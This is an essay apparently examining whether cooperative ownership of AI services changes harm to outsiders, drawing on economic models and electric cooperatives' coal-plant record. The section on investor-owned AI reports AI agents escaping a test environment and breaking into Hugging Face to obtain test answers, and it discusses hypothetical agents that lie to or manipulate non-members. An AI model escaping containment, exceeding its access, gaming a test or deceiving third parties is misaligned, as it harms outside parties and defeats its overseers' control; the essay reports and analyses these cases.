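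Abrardi, Colombo and Mori (2019), in *Conflict between Communities, Citizen Ownership and the Production of Public Goods*, a later version of the 2018 paper, hold that investor ownership can be better than a cooperative only if outsiders are in conflict with users and share an interest with investors. A cooperative already chooses the supply that gives users and owners the greatest combined benefit. An investor-owned monopoly gives those two groups less, so it can be better overall only if outsiders gain more than users and owners lose. Outsiders must therefore prefer the monopoly, as its investors do. If outsiders benefit when people use more of the product, as they might when households switch to cleaner energy, their interests align with those of users and the monopoly cannot be better.

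A common interest is necessary but not sufficient. In the illustration, outsiders prefer the monopoly whenever h is above zero because it halves their losses, but when h is below $20, the monopoly's customers lose more than outsiders and investors together gain. Investors are also weak allies for outsiders. When h is $30, outsiders still lose $1,200 under the monopoly, while investors collect $1,600 and compensate nobody.

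### Giving outsiders a vote

Abrardi and colleagues found that admitting the outsiders as members can produce the best outcome for society but can also make matters worse. They assume that the larger group sets the price, and neither group takes full account of the other's losses.

Suppose in the illustration that h is $30, users and outsiders each get half of any profit, and the rules forbid charging outsiders for a loss. If users are the majority, they keep the price at $20, because outsiders would get half of anything users paid above that. Supply stays at 80 units and the total at $800. If outsiders are the majority, they weigh their half of the profit against the harm and cut supply to 10 units. The total falls to $450, because they give no weight to what the service is worth to its users. Neither majority would choose the best supply, 50 units, which gives a total of $1,250. The monopoly's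 total of $1,200 is also higher than the total under either majority.

Outsiders' votes help more when the harm is greater. If h were $50, an outsider majority would close the service, and society would avoid a net loss of $800. The model does not cover a board like Subvert's, where no group has a majority and the groups must bargain.

### Monopoly or competition

The comparison with a monopoly matters only if the alternative to a cooperative is a monopoly. Competing firms in the illustration would drive the price down to $20 and supply 80 units, as the cooperative does, so outsiders would suffer the same harm from either. If the service also harms its users, outsiders are better off with the cooperative than with competing firms. Suppose that each unit does $10 of harm spread over all the users. The cooperative would take this harm into account and supply 70 units, while competing firms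 would still supply nearly 80, because each buyer would bear only a tiny part of the $10.

The market the Inference Cooperative has entered looks more competitive. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so a seller who charges far above cost should lose customers to others offering it. A small cooperative in such a market has no power over prices, and Abrardi and colleagues observe that a consumer cooperative without that power would be hard to tell apart from a profit-maximising firm. But only a few companies sell the most capable closed models, and each may be able to charge well above cost. Those companies also compete with one another, though, and one that sells at a loss to win customers will encourage more use than a cooperative that sells at cost.

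The monopoly result is therefore a weak reason to prefer investor-owned AI today. It would matter more if a cooperative replaced a dominant provider, for example if all the universities in a country bought AI together. In either kind of market, a cooperative gives outsiders no protection from harm that its members do not feel.

Owners in this model set only the price, so harm can decrease only if people use the service less. The model fits the harm from a data centre's electricity use fairly well, but not the harm from an AI's lies, which depend on what its owners allow it to do.

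### Agents that act for their members

The couriers' agent does harm by acting on someone outside the group. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat an agent's authority to act as a right, and the harm its decisions can do to third parties as an externality of that right. They add, about data markets, that no contract between two parties can internalise a harm to a third. The same is true of a cooperative's charter, however many members sign it. The couriers can promise one another to deal honestly, but the garage owner is not a party to that promise and cannot enforce it.

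An investor-owned provider may even have a reason for restraint that the couriers' cooperative lacks. A company that sells agents to anyone is likely to have both couriers and garages as customers, and the garages may cancel if its agents cheat them. The cooperative gets no income from garages, so it loses nothing by angering them unless they refuse to repair its vans. The company's reason may be weak, since it can favour whichever side pays it more, and many of the people its agents deal with are not customers. But this difference suggests that the cooperatives to worry about most are those whose members are all on the same side of a bargain. A general consumer cooperative with both couriers and garage owners as members would have reason to be fair to both.

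Persuasion raises the same problem, even when the agent says nothing false. Suppose landlords in a town share an agent that writes to tenants about rent increases, and it learns which tenants are too anxious or too busy to object. Each landlord gains when the agent finds wording that gets a tenant to accept. Tenants have no vote on how the agent writes to them, and if most local landlords are members, moving house won't help. It would take experiments to find out how readily today's models would do this, but the landlords would have a reason to ask for it.

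### Data about people who never joined

Member-owned AI can also expose people who have never used it, because data about one person often reveal something about others. Economists call this a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) opens with two people so alike that data about either reveal nearly everything about both. Each person's data are worth $1 to a platform. The first person values privacy at 50 cents, and so sells. The second may value privacy far more, but now has almost nothing left to hide and will accept a price close to zero. That sale also reveals the first person, whose data become nearly worthless too. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing, and the low price does not show that either person was indifferent to privacy.

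Acemoglu and colleagues give another example with two communities of ten people. People in the first share their data because they value their privacy slightly less than the platform values the data, while people in the second value their privacy more than the platform values their data. Even a weak correlation between the two communities' data can make the market do more harm than good. By the paper's formulas, if the second community values privacy at twice what its data are worth to the platform, this happens at a correlation of 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

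A cooperative could solve part of this problem. If both communities joined it and let it decide for them, it would have reason to consider what each person's data reveal about the others, just as the residents considered one another's smoke. If only the first community joined, the cooperative would have no such reason to protect the second, and it might get its members a much better price for data that also expose their neighbours. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) finds that data cooperatives, data unions and data trusts all redistribute the benefits of data towards their members.

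The loss to outsiders can be financial. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) describes a firm that buys data about some consumers and uses it to judge how much others will pay. Whoever collects the data must compensate each person for their own loss from disclosure, but not for anyone else's. The couriers could use the same method as buyers. If they pooled records of what forty garages had accepted for a repair, their agent could estimate the lowest price another garage would take, even though that garage had told them nothing. Most people would probably call this hard bargaining rather than harm, as long as the agent told the truth.

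Outsiders can also gain from other people's data. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of drivers whose locations help others avoid traffic. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which is about advertising based on people's online behaviour, mentions the use of searches to follow the spread of flu. It concludes that it would be difficult to say whether the benefits to others outweigh the harms, and adds that refusing to share data can itself make a person look suspicious. People who stay out of a data cooperative may become more conspicuous as more people join.

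The most serious cases involve people with a strong reason to stay hidden. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) studies how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can identify people who post under pseudonyms. It lists activists, whistleblowers and abuse survivors among those who depend on anonymity, and stalking among the possible harms. An abusive former partner could join a cooperative with open membership. The Inference Cooperative's encrypted enclaves protect members, but they would also prevent the cooperative from noticing that a member was using the service to track someone down.

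### Resources and access

Data centres are the closest match to the river example, because each request uses electricity and the people near the generators or cooling fans may have no connection with the people making the requests. Members who rent servers in another region do not breathe the air there, so they have no selfish reason to pay for filters. At the Inference Cooperative, a member with some of the month's $15 credit left pays nothing extra for another request, and so has less reason to limit their use than the users in the illustration, who paid the full cost of every unit. Investor-owned chat services that charge a flat monthly fee give subscribers the same incentive.

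Outsiders can also suffer because they cannot use the service. Suppose the couriers' agent becomes so good at finding work that couriers without it can't make a living. If the agent wins customers by being faster and cheaper, this is ordinary competition, and the loss does not count as harm under the definition used here. It is much less clear whether the loss counts as harm if the members turn away qualified applicants to keep the advantage for themselves, and doing so breaks the cooperative principle of open membership.

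Members' temptation to exclude outsiders depends on what makes the service valuable. A chat service that helps members write letters is just as useful to them when others have it too, and newcomers who pay for their own use add little to existing members' costs. They may even lower everyone's fees by sharing the fixed costs. But a tool for beating rivals to a contract loses value with each rival who gets it. Membership is therefore easiest to keep open in services where exclusion would do the least harm.

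### Concern for others and the risk of being an outsider

One objection is that members may care about outsiders. In the illustration, if members value one another's money as their own and put a weight w on each dollar that outsiders lose, they will reduce supply from 80 units to 80 − w × h. When h is $22, a weight of about 0.18 makes the cooperative as good for society as the monopoly. When h is $30, the weight has to be two-thirds, which is a lot to expect people to place on strangers' losses. As in the model of Broccardo and colleagues, a much smaller weight would be enough if members cared no more about one another than about outsiders.

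Members also have a selfish reason to think about outsiders, since they are outsiders themselves whenever they deal with another group's AI. A courier whose agent deceives garages in the morning may be deceived by the landlords' agent in the afternoon. If every group's agent lies and the sums are similar, people's losses as outsiders cancel their gains as members, and everyone wastes time checking offers they can no longer trust. Most members might therefore prefer that no agent lied.

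But the couriers cannot bring this about by voting to make their own agent honest. Whatever the landlords do, a courier still saves $60 when the agent lies to a garage. Because members are outsiders to other groups, they have a good reason to support a rule that binds every group, but a much weaker reason to restrain themselves while other groups do not. Groups that deal with each other often might manage without such a rule, since each could respond to a lie by refusing to do business. But a garage owner who is short of work and belongs to no group can hardly afford to turn the couriers away.

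## The case that the form of ownership makes little difference

Those who expect ownership to make little difference argue that law, competition and technology largely determine how an organisation treats outsiders, leaving its owners little to decide. A law that applied to member-owned groups would apply to companies too. If courts punished people who invent price quotes to get a discount, the agent would probably tell the garage owner the truth whether it belonged to sixty couriers or to a corporation.

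Competition limits what owners can do, because an organisation that pays for restraint when its rivals don't has higher costs and may lose customers. Technology also limits them, because a cooperative and a company can rent the same open-weight model. If that model invents quotes when asked to arrange a cheap repair, it will do so for both.

### Who ends up owning a firm

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) explains why some firms belong to investors and others to farmers, tenants or staff. He calls everyone who supplies a firm or buys from it a patron. Investors are patrons too, because they supply capital, so an investor-owned firm is a kind of lenders' cooperative.

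Patrons who don't own the firm run the risk that it will overcharge them, lock them in or hide poor quality. Hansmann calls the resulting losses costs of contracting. Patrons who do own it avoid most of these but take on costs of ownership, such as supervising managers, bearing risk and reaching decisions together. The most efficient owner is the group j for which

C(own, j) + the sum over all groups i of C(contract, i, j)

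is lowest. The first term is what ownership costs group j, and the second adds up what it costs every group to deal with a firm that j owns.

Suppose an AI service has only users and investors as patrons. If investors own it, ownership costs $10,000 a year and users lose $30,000 through overcharging and hidden defects, a total of $40,000. If users own it, ownership costs $25,000, because they find it harder to agree, and borrowing from outside investors costs another $10,000. The total is $35,000, so users should own the service. If a new disclosure law halves users' losses under investor ownership, the total for investor ownership falls to $25,000, and investors should own the service.

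Early in the twentieth century, farmers in the United States could not judge the quality of fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. Farmers then set up their own supply cooperatives. Investor-owned firms regained the business once buyers could check quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do.

On this account, an industry's conditions largely determine how its firms are owned, so cooperatives and investor-owned companies may behave differently because they are in different industries. A fair comparison would set a cooperative dairy against an investor-owned dairy, not against an oil company.

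But Hansmann's sum includes only patrons, so it leaves out people who breathe the smoke from a firm's generators but neither buy from the firm nor supply it. The form of ownership that costs patrons least could therefore be the worst for everyone else, and the formula does not imply that outsiders fare equally well under each form.

### Owners who are alike

Hansmann concludes that disagreement among owners is one of the largest costs of ownership. Two or three owners with different interests can negotiate, but larger groups nearly always have similar interests. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk. Worker-owned firms usually have members who do similar jobs, and leading law firms once commonly divided their profits by age to avoid arguments. Investors' interests are easy to align because they all hold the same kind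 of share and want its value to rise.

The users of a general-purpose AI have much less in common. A nurse may want strict privacy, a programmer the strongest model and a student the lowest price. Users also have less need to own the service if they can switch to another seller of the same open-weight model in an afternoon. Their best reason for owning it may be the one the farmers had, since users can't easily check what a provider does with their conversations.

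The Inference Cooperative's answer to such disagreements is to let each member choose. That works less well for a rule about how agents treat outsiders, because the members most likely to opt out are those who would break it.

If Hansmann is right, member-owned AI should last longest in groups whose members want much the same thing, such as couriers, landlords or universities. A cooperative that included both couriers and garage owners would be harder to keep together. Members who want the same thing are also the most likely to be on the same side of a bargain.

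Hansmann also finds that owners benefit even when they hardly control their managers. Vulnerable patrons benefit mainly because the firm does not belong to somebody else, and much less because they run it closely. A cooperative may therefore give its members some protection even if they ignore it. The garage owner, who is not a member, faces somebody else's firm whether investors or members own it.

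### Why users may wait instead of joining

Even a cooperative that costs nothing to govern may lose to a company. Moisson, Dubois and Tirole (2023), in *The (Ir)Relevance of the Cooperative Form*, model users who need a technology that is expensive to develop but costs nothing to supply. The users have enough money and differ only in how much they would pay.

Suppose 100 people want a new AI model that costs $2,000 to train, and the most each would pay for it ranges evenly from nothing to $100. Whoever trains it first will have the market to themselves, because a second identical model would start a price war that drove the price to zero, so its developer could never recover the training cost.

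A company would charge $50, sell to 50 people and take in $2,500. Suppose instead that the 40 people who would pay more than $60 form a cooperative. To earn as much as possible from the other 60, the cooperative would sell them access to the model for $30. Thirty of them would buy, bringing in $900.

However, each of the 40 could have stayed out and bought access for $30 as well. Nobody will therefore join if membership costs more than $30 after deducting a member's share of the $900. The most the cooperative can raise is 40 × $30 + $900 = $2,100, which is $400 less than the company. Larger cooperatives can raise even less:

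| Members | Price to non-members | People with access | Most it can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a company) | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 20 | $40 | 60 | $2,400 |
| 40 | $30 | 70 | $2,100 |
| 60 | $20 | 80 | $1,600 |

The company's advantage lets it develop the model first. Developing the model before people need it costs more, because the money could have been earning interest. At 5% a year, $2,000 grows to $2,100 in one year and to $2,500 in about four and a half, so the cooperative of 40 can afford to train the model one year early and a company can afford to train it about four and a half years early. Companies race one another to the earliest date at which they break even, so one of them always beats the cooperative. Users then pay $50, as they would if nobody could form a cooperative.

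Moisson and colleagues call the cooperative form irrelevant for this reason, not because a cooperative would treat users no better. Without companies in the race, a cooperative of about 45 members could have covered the $2,000 and given some 72 people access for about $28 each. With companies in the race, it does not do so, because the low price that makes it attractive also makes waiting worthwhile.

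If training cost $3,000, neither a company nor a cooperative could raise enough, although the model would be worth $5,000 in total to its users. Moisson and colleagues suggest that governments and donors could subsidise a cooperative in this case.

### Keeping non-members out

The result depends on the assumption that a cooperative cannot commit to excluding non-members. Once it has paid for the model, it profits from every additional person it sells access to, so a promise never to sell to non-members is hard to believe.

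If users did believe it, a cooperative could succeed when development is cheap enough. Suppose a company already charges $50 for its model and developing a second would cost $1,250. The 50 keenest users could pay $25 each for their own model and keep everyone else out. The company's remaining customers would pay at most $50, so its best price would fall to $25. Non-members would pay half as much as before because the cooperative had shut them out and the company still had to win their business. If the cooperative sold to them as well, the two sellers would undercut each other until access was free, and nobody would have a reason to join.

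Moisson and colleagues suggest that limited production capacity could make such a promise believable. A cooperative with only enough servers for its own members would be limited in this way. But refusing new members conflicts with the principle of open membership, so the cooperative would gain its advantage by giving up a feature its supporters value.

### Harm in the waiting model

Moisson and colleagues then add externalities, such as pollution or the resistance that bacteria develop as people use more antibiotics. Unless the harm is severe, the cooperative still sells to non-members, its users prefer to wait, and a company enters the market first. If each extra user does enough harm to the others, the cooperative stops selling to non-members. It must then cover its costs from members' fees alone, and it behaves like a monopoly company. A cooperative may form in that case, but users are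 no better off.

The externalities in this extension fall on people who use the technology or might want to. The garage owner does neither, so he is not in the model. If a company wins the race with or without cooperatives, he presumably faces the same company either way. He can't infer from this how a cooperative would treat him if one did form.

The model also has an exception when customers rent a service month by month and several companies can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Each company then expects to share the profits with the others, so the companies enter the market later and a cooperative can enter first. This may matter for AI because AI subscriptions look more like monthly rentals than single sales. A cooperative would therefore have its best chance in a market where a few companies kept prices high.

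The model fits training much better than inference. The Inference Cooperative did not have to win a development race, because other organisations had already paid to train its models, and its own costs grow with use. The result suggests that members may come to own many services that run AI but few of the organisations that train it. Decisions about training data and testing would then stay with companies and governments.

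### Information instead of votes

Bejan (2024), in *On the shareholders versus stakeholders debate*, argues that whether a firm takes account of a harm it causes depends on its information and market strategy, not on whom it serves. By contrast, Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, hold that shareholders spend too little on preventing risks that would hurt a large firm's workers and customers, and that managers should therefore serve all three groups.

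Bejan's example of such a strategy is a market in "customer rights". Suppose customers must buy a right to use an AI service, and a safeguard that costs the company $100,000 is worth $150,000 to those customers. Adopting the safeguard would let the company sell the rights for $150,000 more, so shareholders who care only about money would approve it, and so would a board that served everyone. This resembles the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result regardless of who starts with the legal rights.

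Bejan's result requires that customers be alike and that their willingness to pay not depend on their wealth. The first condition fits a general-purpose AI poorly. When wealth does matter, the market in rights may fail, though Bejan finds that either kind of firm can still reach an efficient result if it gets the information another way.

An efficient result can also leave people worse off. In the example, the customers' whole gain from the safeguard goes to the shareholders through the price of the rights. The garage owner is not a customer, so he cannot buy these rights. A market that charged him for honest quotes would show how much he values honesty, but most people would think he should get it for free.

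### Investor-owned AI also harms outsiders

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There were about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

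The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, argues that people who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It blames this externality on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

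No court has decided the case yet, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the intrusion happened. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to prefer investor ownership only if member-owned AI would cause more of it than investor-owned AI would.

Suppose that the couriers' agent lies in 8 of every 100 negotiations with garages. Member ownership has helped the garages if a company's agent would lie in 12, hurt them if it would lie in 5, and made no difference if it would also lie in 8. The comparison must also involve the same work under the same laws, and count harm per use. The Inference Cooperative surely does less harm in total than OpenAI, but mostly because it is tiny and trains no models.

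If OpenAI's defence showed that the technology causes such incidents whoever is in charge, it would support the view that ownership matters little. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI's culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all those companies depend on investors or belong to larger companies that do, and no cooperative trains models of that kind, so the pattern could come from the technology, the pressure to grow or both.

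The OpenAI defendants are a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, so OpenAI is not an ordinary investor-owned firm either. If California's allegations are true, this structure did not prevent the harm. That would be a reason not to rely on legal form alone, though it would be little evidence of what voting members would have done.

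Member ownership might matter more in Florida's June 2026 case against OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of its users' safety. In a consumer cooperative, many of those users would have votes, but Hugging Face would not unless it was a member.

### What rules leave to owners

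Owners or their managers make the decisions that law, competition and technology do not settle. Hansmann himself describes ownership as the right to use whatever discretion a firm's contracts leave open. Competition is often too weak to remove that discretion. Kelsey and Milne (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, find that when a firm has market power, the usual monopoly distortion is smaller if consumers take part in its decisions. Who governs a firm can therefore change what it does, although outsiders may be harmed by the extra use that lower prices bring.

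The law constrained OpenAI only loosely. By California's account, the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Regulators could not act on the other incidents until they learned of them, so in the meantime the company decided how closely to watch its agents. The penalty may also be a weak deterrent. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants binding orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, but those remedies would come after the harm.

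In practice, the law restrains the couriers even less. Inventing a competitor's offer may well be illegal, but the garage owner would have to discover the lie, prove it and sue over $60. He almost certainly won't, whatever liability rules a legislature writes. For small, hidden harms like this one, the instructions owners give an agent may be the only protection an outsider has. A vote for honesty would then protect the garage owner more than the law does, provided the agent obeyed it. But the couriers could also vote to let the agent lie for the discount, and a cooperative whose managers came to run it like an ordinary company might never hold the vote.

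## What cooperatives' environmental record shows

If member ownership reduces harm to outsiders, cooperatives should pollute less than investor-owned firms that do the same work. If it shifts harm onto outsiders, they should pollute more, and if ownership matters little, they should pollute about as much. Pollution is a good test of the three positions because it can be measured and it reaches people who aren't members. In a few industries, cooperatives work alongside enough other firms to allow a comparison.

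The best of these industries is American electricity, in which about 900 cooperatives supply 42 million people. *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith, 2026) traces their growth to the 1930s, when private companies saw too little profit in connecting farms and the federal government lent farmers the money to do it themselves. These are consumer cooperatives with elected boards, and most only run local power lines. The local cooperatives jointly own about 60 larger supply cooperatives, which generate or buy their power. Many of the supply cooperatives burn coal.

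According to Kwok and colleagues' calculations, members have some selfish reason to cut the soot they breathe but almost none to cut carbon dioxide, because all 42 million people are only about one in 190 of those it affects.

Outsiders gain a lot when coal plants close. *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?* (Davis and Weber, 2025) cites an estimate that the yearly damage from American power plants fell by more than $100 billion between 2010 and 2017, and closures were among the largest causes.

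### Which owners closed their coal plants

American coal plants have four main types of owner. Investor-owned utilities usually serve a fixed area at prices that a state regulator approves. Public utilities belong to governments, often towns. Independent producers compete to sell power and have no captive customers. The remaining plants belong to cooperatives.

In *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, Trachtman and Alder followed 479 coal plants that supplied the grid in 2002 and recorded how much of their capacity was still operating each year through 2022. During that time, cheap gas, renewable power and stricter pollution rules pushed coal into decline.

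| Owner | Plants in 2002 | Gigawatts in 2002 | Gigawatts in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 227 | 198 | 120 | −39% |
| Public utilities | 76 | 42 | 26 | −38% |
| Independent producers | 97 | 67 | 30 | −56% |
| Cooperatives | 32 | 18 | 16 | −11% |

The counts by owner add up to only 432 plants, and the statistical comparison uses 452, so the exact sample is a little uncertain.

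These totals don't reflect when each plant closed or how old it was. To capture timing, Trachtman and Alder scored each plant by adding up the share of its 2002 capacity that operated in each of 20 years, ignoring any expansion. A plant that kept all its capacity scores 20, and one that kept all of it for ten years and half for the next ten scores 15. They then compared cooperatives' plants with those of investor-owned utilities using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

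| What the comparison allows for | Extra years of operation at cooperatives' plants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.42 |
| The plant's size and age, the utility's size, and whether the plant is in a competitive market | 2.00 |
| All of these, plus the county's population, income, racial make-up and remoteness, and the state's politics, wealth, and coal and gas output | 1.23 |

About half of the original gap therefore comes from circumstances other than ownership. Plant age matters most, because cooperatives' plants were newer and newer plants tend to close later whoever owns them. Leaving age out of the last comparison would raise the gap from 1.23 years to 2.24. The remaining 1.23 years is about the difference that six years of plant age would make.

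Trachtman and Alder call the relationship small but robust. Cooperatives' plants closed later in every version of the comparison. But cooperatives owned only 32 of the plants, and the 95% confidence interval for the final estimate runs from about 0.1 to 2.4 years, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Trachtman and Alder also acknowledge that they may have missed other differences between the owners.

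They found no significant difference among the other three types of owner after making the same adjustments. Public utilities have no investors, yet they closed coal plants at about the same pace as investor-owned utilities. The absence of investors therefore seems to have made little difference on its own.

Davis and Weber's study of 1,189 coal-burning units (a plant can have several) from 2010 to 2023 provides a partial check on these results. In any given year, units owned by investor-owned utilities were about 35% less likely to close than similar units owned by independent producers. Units owned by public utilities and cooperatives were about 55% less likely to close, but the study treats these owners as one group, so it doesn't show how cooperatives did on their own. The 35% difference also conflicts with Trachtman and Alder's finding that independent producers and investor-owned utilities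 did not differ significantly. But neither study gives reason to think that cooperatives closed coal plants sooner than investors did.

Cooperatives have nonetheless been moving away from coal at about the national pace, though they started out more dependent on it. *A new era for rural electric cooperatives* (Abhyankar, Paliwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that coal's share of cooperatives' generation fell from 41% to 32% between 2016 and 2021, while the national share fell from 30% to 22%. Just 16 supply cooperatives owned 85% of the cooperative coal capacity that still had no closing date. Most supply cooperatives own little or none of that capacity, so the cooperative form can't fully explain the continued reliance on coal.

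### Why cooperatives kept burning coal

One explanation is old debt. Electric cooperatives have no shareholders to put up capital, so they borrow to build. Trellis' *How coops could power rural economic development with renewables* explains that some supply cooperatives have pledged their coal plants as security for loans, so closing a plant is a risk to the lender. At Seminole Electric, for example, building and refitting coal plants accounts for 75% of the debt (Loeb 2026, *Electric Cooperatives*).

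Debt alone is a poor reason to keep a plant open. Suppose a cooperative owes $300 million on a coal plant that costs $50 million a year to run, and new wind and solar farms could supply the same power for $40 million a year, including the cost of building them. The members owe the $300 million either way, so closing the plant would save them $10 million a year. But if the lender can demand the full debt on closure, or nobody will lend the money for the new farms, the cooperative has to keep the plant running, which leaves both its members and its neighbours worse off.

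Light regulation and lack of access to tax credits are two further explanations. States often exempt cooperatives from clean-energy rules. Cooperatives generally pay no federal income tax, so until 2022 they could not claim the tax credits that made wind and solar power cheaper for companies. They could buy power from developers who did claim the credits, but Trellis suggests that supply cooperatives accustomed to owning their plants may have been reluctant to do so.

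Public utilities help test these explanations because states often exempt them too, and they also pay no federal income tax. If regulation or tax credits were the main cause, public utilities should also have been slow to close coal plants, but in Trachtman and Alder's comparison they were not. Unlike cooperatives, public utilities have access to municipal bonds and local taxes, which is why Trachtman and Alder suspect that limited access to finance held cooperatives back. The argument is weaker if public utilities were also slow, which Davis and Weber's combined figure does not rule out.

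Lighter regulation of cooperatives may still have contributed. According to Smith, as of 2020 only seven states could fully regulate how cooperatives served their members, and North Carolina set them a lower renewable-energy standard than it set for investor-owned utilities. But more regulation doesn't always mean less coal. Regulators let investor-owned utilities earn a return on the money they put into a plant, and Davis and Weber argue that this gives the utilities a reason to keep it open. American Action Forum's *Examining Policies That Preserve Coal in the Generation Mix* describes a 2023 Kentucky law that presumes against closing any fossil-fuel generating unit.

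Long contracts can also prevent local cooperatives from buying cleaner power when their members want it. Loeb reports that 65% to 70% of the energy comes through "all-requirements" contracts, which commit a local cooperative to one supplier for decades. In the legal analysis *Greening the Old New Deal*, Pacyniak (2020) argues that the incentives inside supply cooperatives discourage sensible planning for climate change. The paper describes local cooperatives in Colorado and New Mexico whose own supplier hindered their efforts to lead the move to low-carbon power. Pacyniak would require supply cooperatives to produce rigorous long-term plans and let state regulators oversee the fees for leaving.

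Four local cooperatives have each paid millions of dollars to leave Tri-State, the supply cooperative for much of that region. Loeb reports that they objected to its reliance on coal and its slow progress, and that one of them, Kit Carson, now gets 60% of its power from renewable sources. Tri-State has since raised its renewable targets. The threat of departure seems to have had some effect, but only members could make it, not people who live downwind of a Tri-State plant and buy their power elsewhere.

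### Whether members gained from the coal

The last explanation is that members accepted the pollution because they wanted low bills. This would support the case that member ownership shifts harm onto outsiders, but it requires coal to have been cheap. Even completely selfish members would vote to close a coal plant that raised their bills, so selfishness can't explain why such a plant stays open.

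Abhyankar and colleagues modelled the cheapest mix of power sources for 11 medium and large supply cooperatives. In the model, the cooperatives close all their coal plants by 2032 and build about 50 gigawatts of wind and solar power. Most cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 80% to 90%, and wholesale costs fall by 10% to 20%. Abhyankar and colleagues add that, with federal subsidies, new renewable power near each coal plant costs less than running the plant.

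This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Abhyankar and colleagues built the closure of all the coal plants into their model, so it doesn't show that closing them all is cheapest. When they let plants close on their existing schedule instead, 8.6 of the 11.5 gigawatts stayed open, although coal then supplied only about 7% of the cooperatives' own generation. The study also calculates savings by comparing costs in 2032 with costs about ten years earlier, rather than with 2032 costs if the coal plants stayed open. Tax credits would pay for about half of the $80 billion investment, and cooperatives could not claim those credits directly before 2022. One author works for the Sierra Club, which campaigns against coal.

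Other evidence suggests that coal was a bad deal for members. Energy Central's *Trump, coal, and the bite of economic reality* reports that a coal unit at Springerville was Tri-State's most expensive large source of power in 2024. According to Loeb, cooperative members in 39 states paid 23% more for energy in 2019 than customers of investor-owned utilities, though partly because cooperatives have fewer customers per mile of power line. Smith argues that members got more expensive and dirtier power because few of them vote and boards have made themselves hard to remove. Inside Climate News' *A Legacy of the New Deal, Electric Cooperatives Struggle to Democratize* describes members pressing such boards for openness and renewable power.

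Coal was probably better value for members in the early years of Trachtman and Alder's study, which begins in 2002, so members may well have gained at outsiders' expense then. Gas from fracking had brought wholesale prices down by about 2010, and wind and solar became competitive later. After prices fell, poor governance and a lack of finance explain the record better than selfishness does, because members were losing money too.

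Giving members more control would reduce coal smoke if boards ignored members who wanted cheaper and cleaner power, but it would not help people downwind if the members wanted coal.

### Federal money and the demand from data centres

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 removed several financial obstacles. It let tax-exempt organisations receive the value of clean-energy credits in cash, and it set aside $9.7 billion in grants and loans for rural electric cooperatives. Abhyankar and colleagues report that 157 cooperatives applied and asked for more than twice the money available. This response suggests that a lack of finance had been holding many cooperatives back, although subsidies attract applicants whatever they think of coal.

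Loeb counts only 43 cooperatives that received any of the $9.7 billion. The Trump administration froze payments in early 2025 and later released some, but it also cancelled some contracts under related programmes. A tax law in July 2025 made the wind and solar credits expire sooner. Projects had to begin construction within a year to keep the old terms, and that deadline has passed. A project that starts now must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. The savings that Abhyankar and colleagues calculated relied on credits lasting until 2032, so a cooperative planning its first wind farm today can't count on those savings.

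AI has made old coal plants more valuable. Davis and Weber write that since 2024 demand from data centres has turned a surplus of power into a shortage, and that units still open in 2023 are now more likely to stay open. The National Mining Association (2026), which represents coal producers and so has an interest in the claim, argues that coal generation held down electricity costs in 2025 as gas prices rose. If it is right, some cooperatives' members may now be saving money from plants that used to cost them extra, while outsiders still bear most of the damage from the carbon dioxide. Those members would be gaining at others' expense, even if the plants originally stayed open because of poor governance.

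### Worker cooperatives and employee-owned companies

Worker-owners might take more care than electricity customers, because they often live near the factory. *Eco-Innovation in Worker Cooperatives and Investor-Owned Industrial Firms* (Basterretxea, Fernández-Sainz and colleagues, 2024) compared 57 establishments of worker cooperatives with 661 other industrial establishments in Spain's Basque Country. It used official survey data on eco-innovations, which are new products or methods that do less environmental damage than a firm's previous ones. Between 2019 and 2021, 73.7% of the cooperative establishments introduced at least one, compared with 52.7% of the others.

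Size and exports may explain much of this gap. Establishments with eco-innovations averaged more than twice as many employees as those without, and exported more. The cooperatives were also larger than average, with 8% of the establishments but 15% of the jobs, and exported more than the investor-owned firms.

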